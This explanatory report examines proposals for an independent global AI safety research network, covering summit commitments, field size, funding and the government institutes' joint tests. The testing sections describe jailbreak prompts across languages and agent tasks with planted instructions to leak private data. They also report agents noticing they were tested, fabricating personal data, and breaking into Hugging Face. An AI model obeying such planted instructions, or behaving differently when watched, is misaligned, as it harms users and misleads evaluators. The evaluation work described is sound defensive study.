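# A global network for independent research on frontier AI safety: organisation, funding and capacity in developing countries

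## What would a global network for independent AI safety research be, and why was it proposed?

A global network for independent AI safety research would link scientists in many countries who study how the most capable AI systems can cause serious harm. The companies that build those systems would have no say in what the scientists ask or publish. Governments took up the idea in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union, meeting at Bletchley Park in England, resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network. As of October 2026, no organisation fits this whole description. The closest is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government testing bodies. The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI wrote in its first report, in July 2026, that the institutions needed for independent assessments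 of capability and risk "remain embryonic", according to The Indian Express article *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

The proposal responds to two concerns. The first is that developers do much of the safety testing of their own products and have an interest in good results. The second is that the harm crosses borders. The chairs of the Bletchley round tables pointed out, in notes included in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), that a system made in one country can quickly be in use in another. A country with no AI industry therefore carries part of the risk, but it mostly has to rely on the developer or a few foreign governments to estimate how large the risk is.

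### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 the Bletchley chairs gave GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, as their example, but it is no longer at the frontier. AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to measure and reduce that risk. For example, a team might study whether a chatbot helps an unskilled person mount a cyberattack, then look for safeguards that would prevent this. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The same team might give the model fifty hacking tasks on a sealed-off computer and count how many it completes, first with its safeguards on and then with them off.

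Tests like that need compute, the specialised computing power used to train, run and test AI models. It can be a warehouse of AI chips or an hour rented on a few of them. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first at the Bletchley summit and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Others take different forms. According to the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, Singapore built its institute out of an existing research centre, and the European Union gave the role to its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law.

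In this report, research is independent when neither the developer of the system being studied nor any funder with a stake in the result controls the research questions, methods or publication. This includes work by a university laboratory that chooses and runs its own test of a company's model and publishes the result even if the company objects, but not work by a contractor, however careful, who needs the company's consent to publish.

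A body can be independent of developers, of governments or of any single donor without being independent of all three. The Bletchley chairs wanted standard tests from "trusted external third parties" and named the British and American institutes as examples. Those institutes are independent of the companies, but they are government bodies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to show what state influence can look like, because governments approve the summary of each of its reports line by line. Some contact with governments is unavoidable if anyone is to act on the science. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that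 governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and that scientists need freedom from political influence if their assessments are to be credible.

Dependence on a single donor is easier to overlook. A laboratory may take no money from companies or ministries but depend on one foundation's grant, and it could have to close if that foundation loses interest. Having several donors helps but does not guarantee independence. The UN panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but Tucker and colleagues found no funding amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests in the panel's first report. They add that this is not evidence of capture.

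### What the governments promised at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, contains the promise in a single sentence near its end. The signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The network was to encompass and complement existing and new collaborations, and supply the best available science for policy and "the public good". Their agenda also included building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing tests, metrics and public-sector expertise, and they agreed to meet again in 2024.

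The commitment to "support" a network is weak, because a government could meet it either by founding a new organisation or by continuing its existing joint projects and calling them a network. The signatories did not specify an amount of money, a fund or who would pay. They set no rules for who could join, and did not settle whether the members would be states, institutes, universities or individual scientists. They also did not say who would choose the research questions or decide who sees the results. The word "independent" does not appear in the declaration. The commitment on developing countries is weaker still, as the signatories only "welcome" policies that could help such countries strengthen their AI capacity, although Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were all among the countries represented.

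The chairs' summaries fill some of these gaps. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses the word "independent" for two undertakings. The countries backed an "independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel on which each participating country could have a representative. The companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Governments were to lead that testing, so "independent" meant little more than independent of the developer. At the scientists' round table, the chair reported that the group of people who design and evaluate AI is "tiny", and asked for "geographical and linguistic inclusion".

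The Chair's Summary notes that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Some participants considered access to data and compute among the most critical conditions for AI safety, and this access directly affects who can do the research. The money announced at the summit was for development, not for studying frontier models. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners put forward £80 million to support responsible AI across Africa.

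A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a plan by ten countries, the European Union and the leading AI companies to test the next generation of models before and after release. All ten countries were rich, and China, which had signed the declaration the day before, was not among them. The governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and to look at helping developing countries build their own testing capabilities. Keeping the group small can be defended because unreleased models are sensitive property, and the document refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". But the small group already had the companies' cooperation, while the inclusive network had only a sentence in the declaration.

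### Safety research as a public good

In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice, called AI safety "a global public good" and asked for international research funds, as Nathan Gardels reported in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They based the claim on the global nature of the risks. Economists use the term more narrowly, for something like a lighthouse, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A published method for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested also qualifies. If Japan pays for the method and Kenya uses it, Japan loses nothing, and Japan cannot stop Kenya from reading the paper once it is published.

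Too few people pay for such goods. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $1 million to each of 50 countries. Together they would gain $50 million, but any country that paid for the project alone would lose $9 million, so each does better to wait for another to pay. If all wait, nobody does the research. This is the economic case for sharing the cost among many countries.

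A country with enough at stake may pay for research alone, but it will tend to choose research that meets its own needs, in its own languages and on the risks that worry its own ministries. The UN panel noted that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that current models are trained for only a small fraction of them, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Nigeria can use, for free, a finding that a model refuses dangerous requests in English, but the finding may be weak evidence of how the model handles the same requests in Hausa.

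Most of the resources researchers need are not public goods. An hour of compute used by one team is unavailable to others, and a developer can refuse any outsider access to its model. A country can therefore have free use of every published result and still be unable to produce or check one itself.

Some findings also do not meet the definition. Governments test models for risks to national security and keep some of the results secret. Other results are dangerous to publish, because a full account of how a researcher bypassed a model's safeguards against weapons advice would show others how to do it. The Bletchley chairs supported sharing evaluation tools but warned that doing so did not remove the risk. Tests can also become less useful once published, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data, which would make a high score meaningless.

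A third group of findings helps developers build stronger models. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, and also makes it a better product. Companies will pay for that kind of research without an international fund, and they have a reason to keep it to themselves. A network that published such work might speed up the development whose risks it was meant to study. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for research that no company can sell and that is safe to publish, such as work on how to measure risk and checks of developers' claims. For other research, someone has to decide who may see which findings. The governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 accepted this in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which puts the joint creation of evaluations next to "appropriate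 research security practices".

### From Bletchley to Geneva

That statement also turned the Bletchley promise into a smaller, more definite one, for a network "among key partners", which became the present Network. The ten countries and the European Union that had agreed the testing plan also backed this network. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) that joint research with developing countries was also needed, as were tests that take account of linguistic diversity. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 added a call for capacity-building in developing countries; 58 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, Business Standard reported. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with 88 other countries listed by India's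 Ministry of External Affairs (2026). It added a voluntary Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. (The declaration's "International Network of AI for Science Institutions" is about using AI in science, not safety research.) The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, added a forum in which every government has a seat.

Over these three years, more countries joined the discussions and safety research became a lower priority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, finds that universal access to AI technology was the one recurring theme in the Geneva statements that might produce commitments. The delegations offered very little on how to keep AI development from threatening peace or security. In the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first,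 while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The two aims overlap, since a country that can test a frontier model in its own languages gains both capacity and protection. Governments' views on this may become clearer in 2027, when Switzerland hosts the next summit and the UN dialogue moves to New York.

### Three tests for any proposal

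A proposal for a wider network has to address the gaps that the Bletchley signatories left. The network needs money that is both adequate and stable, and an institute can have one without the other. According to the Centre for Future Generations' figures for 2024, the British institute had more than £100 million and a commitment to maintain its yearly funding until 2030. The American institute had $10 million for a single year and depended on Congress for the next. Canada's had a modest 50 million Canadian dollars, but its funding was set for five years. Research that follows successive generations of models needs funding committed years ahead, because few people will leave well-paid jobs in industry for a post that may be cut in the next budget.

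The network also needs participation across regions. Attendance at meetings is a poor measure of this. A better one is whether researchers in Nairobi or Jakarta help to choose the topics, run the tests and co-author the papers. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* summarises a side meeting in Geneva where participants asked for a safety architecture that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West.

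Finally, people have to be able to trust the findings and use them. Trust depends on the three kinds of independence, but to use the findings, countries also need their own experts who can interpret them. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Common standards would help. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes up a Costa Rican suggestion of minimum interoperability by 2027 and lists what this would require, including shared terminology, comparable classes of risk and evaluation methods that work in many languages.

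Meeting one of these demands can make another harder to meet. One rich donor could supply the money within months, but readers in other countries would then have grounds to doubt the findings. Each new member makes the network more representative but adds another place from which a dangerous result could leak.

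## Who does AI safety research today, and who pays for it?

A wider network would have to draw on a small field. In September 2025 the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. Much of the work outside companies and governments depends on private donors, and most of that money comes from one American couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

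### The people and their employers

The author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The technical list has no totals by employer, but its entries add up roughly as follows.

| Employer | Full-time staff, 2025 | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
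| Government bodies | 50 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| University groups | 130 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Specialist evaluators | 50 | METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
| Other non-profits, start-ups and training programmes | 300 | Apart Research 40, Goodfire 29 |

By these figures, most technical safety staff work outside the developers, though that does not make their work independent. Developers' own teams have the best access to unreleased models, but their employers control what they publish. University groups choose their own questions but cannot build models as large. Of the notable AI models of 2025, 87 came from industry and one from a university, according to *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper from the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings together governments, companies and charities.

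Small non-profits sometimes do work that one might expect a regulator to do. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, which had ten staff on the 2025 list, helped run an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The headcount is too low in some places and too high in others. A university researcher commented, and the author agreed, that it measures staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It therefore leaves out, for example, an academic who spends half the year attacking chatbots' safeguards but describes herself as a language-model researcher. The policy list, by contrast, counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It also includes a protest group, Pause AI, and 15 people at a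 grant-maker, so 500 is too high as a count of policy researchers. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

The count has no column for country, so it is a poor guide to where researchers live. Its 70 technical organisations include only one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's ten-person group at Peking University. This may be due more to gaps in the search than to a lack of groups in China, and the same commenter suggested looking for missing groups at Chinese research institutes.

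Publication data could identify academics whom a list of organisations misses. In one simple attempt, the author found more than 300 researchers on Google Scholar with the label "AI governance", up from 45 in 2022. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and people already doing the work adopt a label when it becomes fashionable. Counting papers avoids that problem but requires a rule for what counts as a safety paper. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably could be counted or left out, so a country's share would depend partly on the rule.

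The figures are also more than a year old. In the author's model, technical staff grow by 21% a year, which would give about 750 by late 2026. Recent grants suggest that some organisations are growing faster. For example, Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity.

### The money

Published funding figures mix cumulative totals for several past years, pledges for future years, and annual amounts. The Paris Peace Forum used all three in its funding map and warned that they were not directly comparable.

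The Forum credits the largest funder, the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), with some $330 million in AI-risk grants by 2023. That figure comes from a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff, not from the funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 commitments alone exceed the Forum's total for all years to 2023. The Forum's other figure, about $40 million for a 2025 call for technical research, is the amount Coefficient Giving expected to award, not a record of payments.

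A partial check comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a website through which donors finance projects. Manifund found $324 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient's main AI fund in the public database, and another $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The database is incomplete and lacks Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution.

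Committed money may also take years to spend. Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years, and Redwood's grant of more than $70 million covers two. Fieldbuilding includes courses and career grants, so not all of the billion dollars will pay for research.

The table keeps the three kinds of sum apart. A dash means that the sources named give no comparable figure.

| Funder | Total over past years | Pledge or multi-year budget | Single year | Figures from |
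|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundations and donor funds** | | | | |
| Coefficient Giving | about $330M by 2023 | – | $168M (2024), $351M (2025), over $1B expected (2026) | Paris Peace Forum; Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $204M by June 2026 | – | over $60M (2025) | Paris Peace Forum; Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $216M since 2019 | – | $35M (2025), $64M (2026) | Manifund |
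| Macroscopic | – | – | $30M (2025), up to $100M planned (2026) | Manifund |
| Astralis Foundation | over $30M in its first 18 months | – | about $100M planned (2026) | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | $125M over five years, for AI in general | $10M for safety (2025) | Paris Peace Forum; Manifund |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | €50M over three to seven years | – | Manifund |
| **Governments** | | | | |
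| British institute | – | more than £100M | – | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| American institute | – | – | $10M | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| Canadian institute | – | C$50M over five years | – | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| **Companies** | | | | |
| Nvidia | – | compute valued at $250M over five years, for British research | – | Manifund |
| AI Safety Fund (companies and private donors) | – | over $10M (2023) | – | Paris Peace Forum |

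Adding up a column would count some money twice, because Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give and several of the funds give money to one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic also support causes other than AI safety.

The government figures date from 2024. Outside researchers cannot always apply for money from a government institute, even one with a large budget. Japan's institute tests models but commissions no external research, and Germany's, which its National Security Council approved in June 2026, had funded none by July. The American institute does not fund outside work either, but the National Science Foundation does, although its own budget is under pressure. It runs a programme with the defence research agency DARPA that offers American universities about $1.5 million per project. Italy set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but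 the money goes to companies as venture capital. Canada has a research programme of about C$27 million. Britain has one of the most developed sets of public grants, including the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Researchers abroad can apply to several of the British schemes. The Paris Peace Forum concluded that most G7 countries rely on evidence that others produce and pay for.

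Neither funding map estimates what developers spend on their own safety teams, which may be the largest part of company spending on safety. Companies' announced contributions are often in kind. For instance, OpenAI's $1 billion pledge of September 2026 consists of subsidised access to its own cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. This support may well protect water utilities and small banks, but it is not a grant for research.

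### The 400-to-1 estimate

The Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropies spend roughly one dollar on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable. In an endnote, it bases this ratio on about $200 million a year from foundations and hundreds of billions of dollars a year in global investment in AI capabilities, a figure it draws from Stanford University's *AI Index*.

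A ratio of 400 to 1 doesn't match these figures, because 400 times $200 million is $80 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the ratio is at least 1,000 to 1.

The white paper's figure for safety funding is also out of date. Manifund's table adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an estimated $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting in both. If investment in capabilities is $200 billion, it exceeds safety funding by about 350 to 1 in 2025 and 110 to 1 in 2026. That investment has also grown, so the real ratio for 2026 is probably higher. The white paper's ratio of 400 to 1 is a plausible order of magnitude for 2025, but it does not follow from the paper's own inputs.

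Counting government and company spending would narrow the gap, but it is hard to estimate by how much. Suppose that government institutes together spend $100 million a year, and that each of the 90 safety staff on the list at frontier developers costs $1 million in pay and compute. Both dollar figures are invented for illustration. They would raise the 2025 safety total from $570 million to $760 million and bring the ratio to about 260 to 1. If the developers had 900 such staff, the ratio would fall to about 130 to 1. The unknown size of the company teams matters far more than the institute budgets. Including those teams would also make the ratio measure all spending on safety, whereas a global network needs to know how much supports research that developers do not control.

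The ratio also doesn't show how much safety research would be enough, because some of that work, such as testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack, costs far less than training the model. The Paris Peace Forum itself thinks that how funders allocate money is a bigger problem than the amount. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth, and has responded by cutting the number of people who must approve a grant. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman received approval for $10 million, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after his first conversation with Coefficient. However, an American philanthropy official told the Forum that five months from call to payment was the best case, and that paying organisations outside the United States caused further delay, which may matter more to a researcher in Lagos than the total amount of funding.

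### The risk of few donors

Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a research fund it financed had committed some $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. The fund disappeared with the company, and the Paris Peace Forum reports that grantees lost their support overnight, first in the United States. The Forum does not say how many found other funding, but it was concerned that no other funder was ready to step in.

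Thirty million dollars in nine months was a substantial sum for the field at the time. Coefficient, the largest funder, had given about $330 million in total up to 2023. If Coefficient's money stopped today, the damage would be far greater. It accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table, and a little over half of the expected total for 2026. This fall in its share is encouraging. If the 2026 forecasts hold, the other funders together will give more than all the funders, including Coefficient, gave in 2025.

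The donors behind the funds are less varied than the list suggests. According to the forum discussion *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient put its money from all other donors at over $200 million in 2025, across every cause it supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund long relied on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in 2026 Moskovitz became its second funder and provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. If he lost interest in AI safety, both sources of funding would shrink.

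Funding can also fall or stop without a funder going bankrupt. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to its public records. It closed in August 2026, and a smaller fund replaced it. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money did not seem to have materialised and that the promise was no longer on the fund's website.

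### New foundations built on AI wealth

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its assets rose from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that is OpenAI stock and rights to more of it, so the figure moves with the company's value. The foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Almost all of this went to community groups in a $40.5 million round to support AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, as Fortune (2026) reported. Manifund records no AI safety grants by the foundation for that year.

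The OpenAI Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Much of the money went to causes other than safety. The foundation announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) presented more than $125 million in further funding for health data, and in October the foundation added $50 million for American community groups.

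The foundation includes safety in a programme it calls AI resilience, for which it said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Only the part for "AI model safety", which would support independent testing, industry standards and basic research, clearly matches the research discussed here. Manifund found that, as of 1 November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of the grants and had no application route for AI safety work. The amount it has paid for safety research is therefore not known outside the foundation, and the bulletin's forecast of $250 million from it for 2026 is an estimate.

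American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but this rule does not cover the OpenAI Foundation, so it has no legal duty to spend faster. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, valued the foundation's stake at about $220 billion in August 2026 and calculated that its planned $1 billion was 0.45% of that. At 5%, it would give $11 billion a year.

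The other large fortune belongs to Anthropic's co-founders, who pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which Vota put at roughly $106 billion using Forbes's estimates. The pledge is not specific to AI safety, and its value depends on Anthropic's share price. Coefficient Giving is preparing its grantees for a large increase in philanthropic funding but says the amount and timing are unclear.

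These fortunes would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink several donors' wealth at once, a risk similar to the one FTX posed. These donors also have a financial stake in the companies whose models the researchers would test.

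## What does the existing network of government institutes do?

The Network is the part of the Bletchley promise that governments have put into practice. Its members, all government bodies, compare methods for testing AI models. By July 2026 they had published three joint tests and a first guide for outside evaluators. They have announced no research grants.

### Members and rules

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A UK government press release from December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the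 same ten. Kenya is the only developing country among them, and China, India and Brazil are not members.

Other sources give different counts. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, refers to "ten countries", although one of the ten is the EU. The Seoul agreement of May 2024 had eleven signatories. Germany and Italy were among them, as the Centre for Future Generations noted, but neither is on the current list. Kenya joined later. A notice from Japan's institute, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, counts ten countries in those two tests, but the test reports name nine participants and leave out the United States.

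The members' announcements mention no charter, voting rule or common budget. The institutes appear to work by consensus, publishing what they agree on and listing the rest as open questions. Britain has coordinated the group since December 2025 and leads the drafting of its guidance. Because they had no treaty to ratify, the institutes could begin joint testing before their first meeting. But no member has to take part in any activity. The United States helped run the first test, does not appear in the next two, and then hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

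Each institute apparently covers its own costs, and their budgets differ. Beyond the budgets given earlier, the Centre for Future Generations reported €46.5 million in initial funding for the EU's AI Office and a 2022 grant of 50 million Singapore dollars for the centre that became Singapore's institute. Despite this fairly small grant, Singapore led the second joint test and half of the third.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

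In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They mainly wanted to compare their own methods rather than rank the model, so they used public question sets that they knew were probably too easy. One set contained school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer in the text, to see whether the model would invent one. The table gives the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The reading score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it gave.

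| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1, %) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to two settings, the maximum length of an answer and the rule the scoring program used to find the final answer. Either setting can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. A model might reach its limit one line before writing the result, or write "eighteen"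 where the program looks for "18".

After the settings were aligned, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test setup had caused more than 60% of the errors Singapore first recorded. Singapore would have had little reason to suspect this if two other teams had not run the same questions.

The reading scores differ for another reason, and neither team made a mistake. The American score is almost ten points higher because that team spent more time working out which instructions got the best performance from the model. An evaluator who wants to know what an ordinary user will get might prefer the British approach. For a dangerous skill, the higher score matters more, because a determined attacker will also try many instructions. In either case, a score is hard to interpret without a description of the instructions.

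The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to design such tests.

### Ten languages, and a machine as judge

Nine members, all but the United States, took part in the next exercise. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), gives the full results. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean,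 Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Native speakers checked the translations. A third model then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and human annotators judged the same answers independently.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. On average, human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not match these results to the models' names. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

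The machine judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. When they disagreed, the machine had most often accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user with a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested getting legal advice. The machine judge accepted the answer because of the caution, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. An evaluator who relied on the machine alone could have introduced an error in the Japanese results larger than the difference between languages the exercise was meant to measure.

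Even an accurately translated prompt could fail as a test. The Canadian institute translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, then assessed the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work had expired at the start of 2016, so the request was lawful, a helpful answer did no harm, and the prompt no longer tested anything.

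The exercise also had limits that more money and staff would have eased. The results for each language come from a single run, and most languages had few annotators to check one another's work. Vij and colleagues therefore treat the figures as indicative. Their account of how the tests failed is a stronger contribution than the figures.

### Agents that use tools

The same nine members then tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. They published their findings in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work.

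Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each of two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others looked innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Still others carried an ordinary risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated so that a failed test could not hurt anyone.

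The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. Even the best results were below those for the weakest category in the earlier chat tests. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so this comparison shows only a likely direction. Machine judges also did worse than before. Their verdicts differed from humans' in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

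The pass rate measured competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail if it was technically unable to finish an innocent task, or pass if it couldn't follow a hidden malicious instruction. On tests for information leaks, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and concluded that the model was probably less able to carry out the harmful instructions rather than more careful. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

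Some failures came from translation rather than from the models. Translators had to adapt both the tasks and the tools' code, and sometimes changed a name in one but not in the other, which broke the tool. A few agents noted that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently outside the test. One created false personal data while advising that such exercises should stay ethical.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They gave two open models hacking puzzles from two collections, one of 40 professional-level tasks and one of 79 generally easier ones, and allowed ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of collection affected success most. Removing a tool,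 rewording the instructions, or doubling the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) made no significant difference. More randomness in the output worsened the performance of model E but not model F. The report's closing summary swaps these two models, which could seriously mislead a reader who looks only at the summary.

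Faults in the test environment mattered more than most of the settings. On the larger collection, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle told the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a direct result. Seah and colleagues thought that a more capable model would have worked around most of these problems. Still, such faults make a model look less able to hack than it is, which is a more dangerous error in a safety test than making it look more able.

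### The new name

In December 2025 the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said the change reflected evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented testing as a way to build the trust people need before they adopt AI. In February 2026 the American agency NIST described more openly national aims. It wanted the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

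The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. In May 2026 the US also renamed its AI Safety Consortium, which FedScoop interpreted as part of a continuing shift away from safety under President Trump (*NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). The article is about American bodies, but it is natural to suspect a similar shift in a network that the United States founded.

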